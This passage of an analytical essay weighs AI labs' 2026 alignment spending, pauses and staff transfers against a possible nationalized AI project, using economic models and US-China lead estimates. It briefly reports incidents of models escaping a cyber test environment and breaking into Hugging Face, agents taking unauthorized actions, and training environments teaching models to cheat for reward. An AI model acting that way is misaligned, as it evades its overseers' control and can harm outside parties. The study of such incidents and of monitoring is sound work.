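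A second 20% figure, easily confused with the old pledge, appeared in August 2026. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began running a monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers. The company said it would not bill customers for this. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would raise the total by 5%.

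Monitoring is valuable, but most of the money spent on it doesn't fund alignment research. A monitor can stop a model from doing something its developer didn't intend, but the same model may try again the next day. The spending does contribute to alignment when researchers learn from the failures the monitor catches. Monitoring costs also grow with the amount of work being monitored. A lab that doubled its risky capability experiments would double its monitoring bill, and could report a sharp rise in "safety compute" without giving its alignment researchers any additional resources.

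In August, around 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, and software screened every action before they took it. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterward and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today. That is a small job for a company of this size, but reviewers' time could become a serious constraint if the agents multiply or the failures get subtler. A state project would need the same kind of reviewers.

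### Pauses, delays and staff transfers in 2026

Companies also delay development for safety. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards good results, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It announced this on 18 August and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Two events prompted the slowdown. In July, OpenAI models escaped the environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, tests of an unreleased model called Astra gave results so strong that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

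OpenAI spent the two weeks hardening its research systems and attacking them to find weaknesses, while running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it said that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Most of the work that Constantin describes is security and monitoring. This work may have made later alignment research safer to carry out, but the full two weeks can't be counted as alignment research.

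Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down, but less than two weeks later it disclosed pauses of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that, after unauthorized actions by its agents, the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Some of those environments stayed closed until staff could review them or better monitoring was ready. The environment pause is closer to alignment, since a badly designed environment can teach a model to cheat for its reward. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies traced part of their trouble to such environments.

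Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted the whole industry to slow down in a predictable and verifiable way rather than through ad hoc decisions. He also said companies needed to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place, which still seemed to be missing. His second point matters more for alignment, since a pause doesn't oblige anyone to do alignment work.

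Anthropic made its largest commitment on 30 November, when it delayed pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Dario Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the teams that run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

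These transfers probably matter more than you would expect from their number, because people who know how to train frontier models are scarce and Anthropic moved them directly from capability research, which reduces capability effort as well as increasing safety effort. But the announcement didn't include how many of the 100 went to each of the four fields. Much of the work Mathur describes is security: closed computing clusters to protect the models from theft, fixes for more than 18,000 security issues, and replacements for outside software. The work most clearly related to alignment is improving reinforcement-learning environments and training data, and checking whether new algorithms leave a model's behavior easy to monitor.

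An earlier transfer at Anthropic had even less to do with alignment. Starting in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped building new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Together, this transfer and the later one moved about 250 people to "safety", but an unknown and possibly small share of them work on alignment.

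If a company uses 6% of its research compute for safety, the six-week delay adds 6 × 6 = 36 percentage-point weeks of safety research before the next model arrives. To gain as much without a delay, the company would have to raise the safety share from 6% to 7% for 36 weeks. A six-week delay can therefore add more safety research than a modest budget increase, provided that safety work continues at its usual rate and the delay holds back the whole model.

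The second condition may not hold. Pretraining is only one stage, and the company can keep improving algorithms, data and existing models while it waits. It could also use the chips reserved for the run to serve customers or do smaller capability experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company loses as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in twelve weeks the year before, so the delay is a larger sacrifice than it looks. But the company can also catch up faster afterward.

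In late October, Anthropic looked unlikely to accept a delay alone. The public version of its prospectus mentioned that the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But thezvi read the prospectus as Anthropic playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as a sign that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic accepted a delay without a public commitment from its rivals to match it. Amodei (2026) announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. The November delay is evidence for that, although its real length won't be known until it ends, and six weeks is far short of the year or two that he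 had said would greatly reduce the risk.

### What counts as safety

Nearly all of these figures are for "safety", a word companies also use for work other than alignment. It can include security to keep outsiders from stealing a model, filters to stop customers from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, and reliability work to keep the service running. Even a perfectly aligned model would need all three. Thieves could still steal and retrain it, for example. A government worried about theft by foreign spies could double its AI project's "safety" budget without spending more on alignment.

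Soni describes Anthropic's 6% and 12% as safety work, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes them as safety monitoring. If monitoring makes up much of the 6%, alignment research gets considerably less than that. But Anthropic's rule for dual-purpose compute excludes some alignment work, such as a training method that makes a model both more honest and more useful. The alignment share could therefore be above or below 6%.

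*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter method. Companies would log every computing job, including who ran it and what code and data it used. They would then sort the jobs into capability work and other work, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. Any job that improved capabilities would count as capability work, even if it also improved safety. This would include a project that is mostly about safety but makes the model slightly more useful, which Anthropic's rule would presumably count as safety.

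They illustrate a possible disclosure with an invented company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 4% on research without much effect on capabilities, 4% on filters against misuse, and most of the rest on serving customers. They think careful auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than the entire 4% that goes to research outside capabilities. Such an audit could confirm that a company had halved its capability research, but not reliably that it had doubled its alignment research.

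In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that slows down, capability research and the customer traffic that feeds it fall from 66% of compute to 20%. Around two-thirds of the freed compute goes to customers, raising their share to 51%. These figures are illustrations, and Dean and Larsen aim to verify a slowdown, so where the freed chips go hardly matters for their purpose.

The figures for the two companies, with the origin of each, are as follows.

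| Date | Measure | Who produced the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI pledges 20% of the compute it had secured by then to Superalignment | Self-reported pledge; unnamed sources say OpenAI didn't keep it | Fortune |
| 2024 | OpenAI staff on the safety of general AI fall from about 30 to 16 | A former employee | Fortune |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Self-reported | Axios, Nolan |
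| First half of 2026 | Anthropic spends at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use | Outside estimate from the company's prospectus | Tom's Hardware |
| One week in July 2026 | Anthropic gives safety 6% of its research compute, and 12% in AI-led research | Self-reported | Soni |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks; monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers | Self-reported | Constantin |
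| August 2026 | Anthropic discloses that it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Self-reported | Axios |
| November 2026 | Anthropic moves more than 100 further staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Self-reported | Mathur, ABC News |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are missing from the table. Anthropic argued in September that other labs could publish measurements like its own, which suggests that they weren't yet doing so. Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the more than 1,100 people who signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. Although the letter is evidence of what some employees want, it doesn't show how much their companies spend on alignment.

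This gap affects the comparison with a state project, because Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer and may well spend a larger share on alignment than its rivals. Suppose three labs of equal size spend 6%, 3% and 1% of their budgets on alignment, an average of 3.3%. If a government merged them and applied the first lab's share to the whole budget, total alignment spending would nearly double. If it applied the third lab's share, the total would fall by 70%. Who runs the merged project could therefore affect alignment spending more than the change of owner.

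The companies' combined budgets also don't show how much they learn from each other. Amodei argues that companies can adopt safety methods another lab has published, and that job candidates push rivals to match good practices. If he is right, each published result benefits several developers, and the private baseline is higher than any one company's spending suggests. But he is describing his own company's strategy and gives no measure of how often it works.

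### What governments pay for

Governments have spent their AI safety money mainly on testing models and on grants. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund for outside alignment research, with £15 million from the government and partners that included companies and charities. The £15 million was worth roughly $20 million, about what Anthropic spends on safety compute in ten days by the estimate above.

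American civilian programs have been small too. Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 for the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2023, the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million program on machine-learning safety, with part of the money coming from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded work on defending models against inputs designed to fool them, which only partly overlaps with alignment.

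For comparison, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, hundreds of times the two American civilian sums combined. All of these amounts were committed or requested between 2023 and 2025, so they show rough scale rather than current budgets.

This contrast is weak evidence that a government would neglect alignment if it owned the labs. Most of the $13.4 billion was for drones and other vehicles, which need hardware and don't raise the problem of controlling a system more capable than its operators. A better comparison would be the share of spending that goes to alignment in a government's own program to build frontier AI, but no such program is public.

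A government that pays for outside research also faces a different choice from one that builds the systems. The funder has no capability budget to take compute from, so it has no alignment share, a, in the sense used here. It may spend little because it believes the companies are already paying for the work, or because it sees its job as checking the companies rather than doing their research. If it owned a lab, it could no longer rely on anyone else to do the work, and it would be responsible for the failures. But it would also have a reason to spend less, because using chips for alignment would delay a system it wanted to use.

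Public spending on tests can prompt further safety effort that companies pay for themselves. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions on the live internet, one of the incidents that led the company to pause training. The institute, a public body, paid for the test, and Anthropic then gave up several weeks of work in its riskiest training environments. Counting only the institute's budget would miss most of that effort. Such testing works partly because the tester and the developer are separate. If Britain owned the developer, the institute would be testing its own government's product and might find it harder to publish an embarrassing result.

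A newly nationalized lab would take over the company's alignment staff, its monitoring systems and the chips already assigned to them. The share it spent on alignment would therefore probably start close to the company's last share, not at the level of these grants, and would change only if officials decided to change it.

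## Freedom from commercial pressure

Officials might raise a nationalized lab's alignment share partly because the lab would no longer have to make money. Investors and customers reward a company for releasing better models, so it uses its chips for capability research and for running the models it sells, and alignment research gets whatever chips are left. A state project could stop serving customers and give many of those chips to alignment. It could also give them to capability research, which in Gan's takeoff model makes a catastrophe more likely than it is under the companies.

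### What investors and customers want

Releases do seem to bring in money. OpenAI told investors in October that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The company had also cut the price of its cheaper models, and customers used them more, so it needs more chips.

Anthropic's spending commitments will keep it under commercial pressure for years. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has promised to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic has $131.8 billion in existing funds, about $79.4 billion from the share offering, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion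 valuation on Wall Street debut*, and $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Together, these cover the next year's payments more than three times over, but only about a quarter of the total. The other $660 billion or so has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders. Anthropic can therefore easily afford more alignment research this year, but it would struggle to raise the remaining money if it fell far behind its rivals for several years.

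A government that stopped selling AI to customers would also lose the revenue they bring in. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. That is about six times what the Pentagon requested for all autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026. If the government didn't replace this revenue, the project would have less money overall, and might not spend more on alignment even if it gave alignment a larger share. It would also learn less from watching models in everyday use.

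### Three tests in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train a more capable model unless adequate safety measures were in place. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy commits Anthropic only to matching its competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. This sets no minimum, since Anthropic may cut its efforts if its competitors cut theirs.

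Kaplan's stated reason for dropping the promise had nothing to do with profit, though the decision is usually attributed to commercial pressure. He said that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, presumably because other developers would carry on. A charity could give the same reason, and so could a state project with a foreign rival. If that was the real reason, Anthropic would have dropped the promise even without investors. But companies have an interest in presenting commercial motives as concern for the world, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

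The stock-market listing on 19 November was a more direct test of how investors affect a developer. The founders hold a majority of the votes, which protects Anthropic's management from ordinary shareholders, but the share price still matters to the people who decide how to use the chips. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders must wait up to a year. Lenders like steady revenue, and the company also hopes to borrow, as Dario Amodei told CNBC in an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

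Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run and said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", Scripps News reports. This would have been a strange time to slow down if investors had controlled the pace of development, but Anthropic had already collected their money, and its founders couldn't be outvoted. It had also kept updating its best existing models in the preceding months. The share price is weak evidence of how investors took the news, because most of the fall from the opening peak came on the first day of trading. A delay would be a harder test if it cost the company a large part of its revenue when it needed to raise money again.

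A smaller decision in the same announcement roughly indicates how much competition reduces caution. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Amodei has suggested a rule of 60 to 90 days for all developers, four to six times as long. He may have other reasons for wanting a longer wait in a general rule, such as giving outside evaluators time to work, but the gap is what you would expect from a company that wants to be careful and is afraid of falling behind.

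Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), blames commercial incentives for spurring a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse. But he proposes that developers slow down together, which he says would not sacrifice commercial advantage. If he is right, the companies mainly fear losing ground to each other, and a common rule could remove much of that fear without nationalization.

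### When markets pay for safety

Commercial pressure can also increase safety spending. Mint reports that Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from around 1,500 in 2025. Most of these are presumably businesses, and a business whose AI agent deletes its files or leaks its data can move to another supplier. Researchers who care about safety can choose where to work, and courts can make a company pay for damage. Both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down in 2026 while under private control.

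Markets reward some safety work much more than the rest. In April, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for public release and gave it only to about 50 vetted partners. In June, it released Fable 5, a version with guardrails that block dangerous requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Paying for the guardrails made commercial sense because they let the company turn a model it had held back into a product. But these guardrails address misuse by customers. Research that would help align a much more capable model three years from now earns nothing this year, and competitors also benefit if the company publishes it.

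Customers also punish only the failures they notice. A customer may be happy with a model that behaves well only under observation, until it does something terrible. Liability doesn't solve this, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and a catastrophe could cost far more.

American nuclear power provides some evidence on how market pressure affects safety when the worst accidents are too rare to measure. In the late 1990s, as several states deregulated electricity, utilities began selling their reactors to independent producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that largely covered their costs, while the new owners depended on market prices. Critics feared that the buyers would cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at the reactors that were sold, about half of all US commercial reactors,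 with changes at the others over the same period. This difference-in-differences method removes nationwide trends and fixed differences between plants, but it assumes that safety in the two groups would have changed similarly without the sales.

Safety seems to have improved. The version of the study in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013) gives these estimates for the effect of a sale:

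| Measure | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the nuclear regulator | −35% |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | −25% |
| Average radiation exposure per worker | −18% |

The estimates for the first three are imprecise because such events are rare, though Hausman could rule out moderate increases. The reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, which gave them more opportunities for accidents, so the improvements were larger per unit of electricity. Safety probably improved because an idle reactor loses its owner a great deal of money. Reactors cost little to run once built, so owners who sold at market prices wanted to avoid any malfunction that might lead to a long shutdown.

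A later reanalysis, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), corrected problems in the data and methods of earlier research on unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller improvement. The improvement was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Neither study found the deterioration that critics predicted. Together, they are fairly good evidence that market pressure didn't make reactors less safe on the available measures, and weaker evidence that it made them safer.

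This result applies only partly to AI. The utilities that sold the reactors were owned by investors, so the study compares private owners under different amounts of market pressure. It is relevant to the argument about commercial pressure, but it doesn't show how a state would run a reactor. In an article on the London School of Economics' American politics blog, Hausman (2014) also cautions that nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown, that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent one, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs. Hausman adds that the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant.

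The last condition matters most for AI. A nuclear operator can lose money over small faults because the regulator may shut down the reactor. No American regulator has standing power to license frontier models, so a developer may keep selling a model that shows early signs of misalignment, even if comparable warning signs would have shut down a reactor. Market pressure would probably do more for alignment if developers lost revenue when their models showed such signs.

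### What replaces the quarterly report

A state project has no quarterly earnings to report, but its managers also have to satisfy impatient people. Congress normally votes on spending every year, and House members face election every two years. A president who has promised a working system by a certain date will want it before leaving office. All of them can recognize a new capability in a demonstration. A good alignment result is often the discovery that a problem is worse than people thought, which is harder to present as progress at a budget hearing.

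Public managers also have trouble saving for later. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, point out that agencies must win political support for new spending and that political limits keep them from building reserves. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, could choose to pay for many years of alignment research from the company's cash without asking a legislature. A government could avoid the problem by granting alignment money for five or ten years at once, and it could bear losses for longer than any company. Both would depend on how much the legislature trusted the project when it set the rules.

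In a government project, deadlines probably threaten alignment work more than budgets do. A project that runs over budget can ask for more money, but one that has promised a system before an election can save time only by doing less. Evaluations and alignment research are tempting to cut because the project has nothing to deliver until the capability work is finished. A company can make the same mistake, but it can postpone a product without embarrassing a head of government.

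### Quality that a contract can't specify

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. Their main example is prisons. A contract can require a certain number of meals and hours of guard training, but it can't describe every situation in which a guard may use force. The contractor can therefore cut costs in ways that make the prison worse without breaking the contract.

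In their model, a manager chooses how much effort x to put into cutting costs and how much effort z to put into improving quality. Cutting costs saves s(x) but reduces quality by d(x). Effort on quality adds g(z), net of the improvements' cost. The contract covers none of this, so the government and the manager bargain afterward and split the gains equally.

A private owner can cut costs without permission, keeping all the savings and ignoring the damage. To get paid for an improvement, however, the owner must reach a deal with the government, and so receives only half of its value. A public manager needs permission for both cost cuts and improvements, so the damage counts in the bargaining. But the government can carry out part of the manager's ideas with somebody else. The manager therefore receives only λ/2 of the gains, where λ is the fraction that is impossible without this particular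 manager, and λ = 1 means the manager is irreplaceable.

Each of them adds effort until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs, which is 1. With s′, d′ and g′ as the effects of one more unit of effort, this gives:

| | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | s′ − d′ = 1 | g′ = 1 |
| Private owner | s′ = 1 | g′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | λ(s′ − d′)/2 = 1 | λg′/2 = 1 |

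The private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. The public manager does too little of both, and improves quality less than the private owner unless λ = 1. Private provision is always cheaper in this model, but its quality can be higher or lower.

The choice depends on how much quality each unit of savings destroys. As a hypothetical example, let s = 10√x, g = 10√z and λ = 0.5, and suppose each unit of savings destroys either 0.2 or 0.9 units of quality.

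| Quality lost per unit saved | Owner | Cost saved | Change in quality | Net gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Private | 50 | +15 | 33.8 |
| 0.2 | Public | 10 | +10.5 | 17.9 |
| 0.9 | Private | 50 | −20 | −1.3 |
| 0.9 | Public | 1.3 | +11.4 | 11.0 |

With these numbers, public ownership is better when each unit of savings lowers quality by more than about 0.63 units. If the manager is irreplaceable, that threshold falls to about 0.33, because the public manager then works as hard on quality as the private owner does.

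Alignment, like a prison guard's use of force, is hard to specify in advance. A government can require a model to pass a list of tests, but it cares most about how the model behaves in situations that nobody thought to test. A developer can save time and chips by shortening evaluations, reusing a flawed training environment or training against the known tests until the model passes. The model still meets the requirements even though the damage may be large, which favors public ownership.

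But alignment also depends heavily on innovation, because nobody yet knows how to align systems much more capable than people. If public researchers gain little from good ideas, a state project may avoid dangerous shortcuts but still fail to find the methods it needs. Hart and colleagues find that schools also combine a risk of great damage from cost-cutting with a need for innovation, and their propositions give no clear answer in that case. They think competition could settle the question for schools, since parents can judge a school and choose another, but customers are much less able to judge alignment.

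The answer for AI may depend on λ. Leading alignment researchers are hard to replace, which suggests that λ is high and that public ownership might not weaken their incentives much. But in the model, an irreplaceable public employee can bargain for half of an idea's value, which civil-service pay rules would prevent. The model also leaves out people who work on alignment because they are worried about AI. They would presumably do this work under either owner if they had enough chips and freedom.

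The model is less encouraging for a state project run by contractors. Hart and colleagues consider private companies well suited to making weapons, because a contract can specify a weapon's performance and because innovation is so important. AI capabilities can also be measured fairly well, so a contractor would have stronger reasons to deliver them than to do alignment work that the tests don't measure. A government that paid companies to build frontier AI could therefore get the same neglect of alignment that it hoped to end, even if the project had no other customers. To prevent this, it would have to keep control over the details of training and evaluation, and employ people who understood them.

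The comparison is limited because the government is the only buyer in the model, whereas AI companies sell mostly to others and could harm people who never buy anything. But Hart and colleagues note that a regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract. This makes the model more useful here, because a company can meet the letter of a safety rule and still cut corners. The main analysis also assumes that the government wants what is best for society. When Hart and colleagues drop this assumption, bribery leads to too much private contracting, because a private owner has more to offer a corrupt politician. Patronage leads to too much public provision, because politicians can reward supporters with public jobs. Similarly, a state AI project that had to spread its data centers across politically important districts would get less research for its money.

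### Do public owners follow safety rules?

Konisky and Teodoro tested whether public owners obey environmental rules as well as private owners do. They expected public owners to do worse, for two reasons. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public agency has to ask politicians or voters for the money. A regulator can also fine a company heavily or even close it, but a fine on a public agency is paid with public money, and the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly close the US Navy, for example.

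They used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They compared public and private facilities using statistical models that accounted for differences such as size, past violations, local income and state.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
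|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules (power plants and hospitals) | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report the results properly | 29% more |
| Fines after clean-air violations | 20% less likely |

The clean-air differences look smaller in absolute terms. About 11% of the plants and hospitals broke the rules in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included all large air polluters, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public facilities were clearly less likely to be fined, but the differences in other penalties were either small or uncertain enough that they could be due to chance.

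Unlike the nuclear plants, the facilities didn't change owners during the study, so an unmeasured difference between public and private facilities could explain part of the result. For instance, public utilities may serve places that private companies don't want to. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against treating the findings as a simple case for privatization. He suggested that public agencies might also improve with stronger incentives and more help.

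Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, so they are a poor model for a national AI project. A town waterworks can run short of money because it can't raise its rates, but funding might be a minor problem for a national project. Such a project would probably be harder to punish than a local utility, since it would have the president's support and no domestic replacement. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, is a closer comparison in this respect. When environmental laws stood in the way of its Tellico Dam, it lost a series of administrative and court battles, and then got an exemption from Congress.

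The water utilities' failures to test and report are the part of the study most relevant to alignment. Konisky and Teodoro consider them a better sign of how ownership affects management than health violations, which a polluted river can cause. An AI project's managers would likewise decide how thoroughly to test a model and whom to tell about the results. If a government nationalized the labs and required such tests, an outside inspector would need the power to stop a training run that the government wanted to finish.

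## From rival companies to rival states

A government is most likely to insist on finishing a training run if it believes a foreign rival is close behind. Nationalization could end the race among American companies, giving a merged project more time for alignment, but it could also intensify the race with China and reduce that time. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a merger makes development safer unless enmity rises too much. Which effect would be larger depends on how far ahead the United States is, how China would respond, and whether a government would use its lead for safety.

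### The case for merging the companies

If a company discovers a serious alignment problem, it can stop its own work but not its rivals'. It can warn the government, but then has to convince officials who can't easily check its claims. Supporters of a national project argue that a merger would remove both obstacles, because the researchers who found the problem would already work for the government and the president could halt every leading American effort with one order.

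A merger would also leave fewer organizations that have to get alignment right. If each project has an independent 10% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one of three projects does is about 27%, compared with 10% for a single project. The actual gain would be smaller, because developers use similar methods and would probably make similar mistakes.

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028 and made the best-known case that safety depends on how far ahead the leading country is. He expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI very quickly. During it, developers may need to stop for something like six months, or move a large fraction of their compute from capability research to alignment. A country two years ahead could slow down in this way, which he calls "cashing in" part of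 the lead, but a country two months ahead would almost certainly keep racing for fear that its rival was about to start an intelligence explosion of its own.

A developer can't use its lead to pause for alignment work if a rival can steal that lead. Aschenbrenner thinks security at American labs is so poor that China could copy their main methods, or take a finished model and then overtake the United States by being less careful. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines how to set up and secure a national project, claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs. If so, better security might help alignment more than a larger budget, because a developer could then pause without giving a thief time to catch up.

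Pooling compute could also lengthen the lead. If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, three equal labs would together move about 1.7 times as fast as each did alone. But the extra speed also shortens the window unless the project slows down later. The plan therefore works only if officials who have spent years trying to get ahead of China are willing to give up part of that lead.

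### How China might respond

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, makes the opposing case. Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce domestic racing by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and a government could restrain separate companies by regulating them. A merger would also end some benefits of competition. For example, companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

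The greater concern is that China might react by merging its own developers, and do it more efficiently than the United States. It might also try harder to steal American models, or slow the American project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Critics of nationalization also point out that governments can sabotage each other's programs, as the United States and Israel did with Iran's nuclear program, whereas companies mostly compete by releasing better products.

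Forethought also argues that a merger could make it politically harder to slow down, even if it increased the lead. A government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China would find it awkward to stop halfway. The time available for alignment would then grow while the share spent on it stayed the same or fell.

Supporters of a national project reply that the government would set its tone. The government could invite researchers from every country and publicly commit to how it would and wouldn't use the AI. That is possible, but American policy has so far gone the other way. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that the White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race".

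How strongly China could respond depends partly on its chips. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and Beijing can't close that gap by decree. But China's compute is divided among several companies. By the same square-root rule, two equal Chinese labs would progress 1.4 times as fast after a merger, even with no new chips.

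Forethought's best guess is that centralization would intensify the race between the two countries, but it stresses that this is uncertain. Overall, it argues against a single project mainly because of the danger of concentrated power, and it puts the probability of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Readers who think such a catastrophe is much more likely could accept most of its analysis and still prefer a merger if they expected China to respond weakly.

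### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI estimates, from data through December 2025, that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing center put a new Chinese model about eight months behind. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so well on public rankings that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested the American lead might have collapsed.

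Later estimates are close to the old average again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch comparison that puts GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article adds that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies are losing access to rented American chips and finding it harder to copy American models.

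The size of the lead also depends on the test. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, as Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen. Comparisons of public releases may also understate the lead, since American companies often hold back their best models for months, and ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this.

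Six months is therefore a reasonable, slightly cautious estimate of the American lead over China. An individual American company's lead over its nearest rival is usually shorter, because that rival is probably another American company.

### The lead as a budget

Suppose a state project is L months ahead, and its progress is proportional to the effort it puts into capability research. It moves a fraction x of that effort to alignment, while its rival continues at the old pace. The rival then gains x months on the project every month and draws level after L/x months. By then the project has moved

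x × L/x = L

months' worth of capability research to alignment. A six-month lead therefore pays for six months of full capability effort, whether the project stops completely for six months or works at half speed for a year.

If a project that devoted 6% of its research compute to safety, as Anthropic does, used up a six-month lead over one year, it could move half of the other 94% to alignment. This would raise the alignment share to 53%, nearly nine times the original. If it used up the same lead over two years, the share would be about 30%.

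The budget shrinks if the merger provokes the rival. If the rival's pace rises to v times its old pace, the effort available for alignment over T months is

L − T × (v − 1).

The examples below use this formula and assume that the project uses up its whole lead. The changes in lead and pace are illustrative.

| Situation | Lead | Rival's pace | Alignment share over one year | Alignment share over two years |
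|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a close domestic rival | 2 months | Unchanged | 22% | 14% |
| State project | 6 months | Unchanged | 53% | 30% |
| State project, merger lengthens the lead | 9 months | Unchanged | 77% | 41% |
| State project, merger lengthens the lead and provokes the rival | 9 months | 25% faster | 53% | 18% |
| State project, merger only provokes the rival | 6 months | 25% faster | 30% | 6% |
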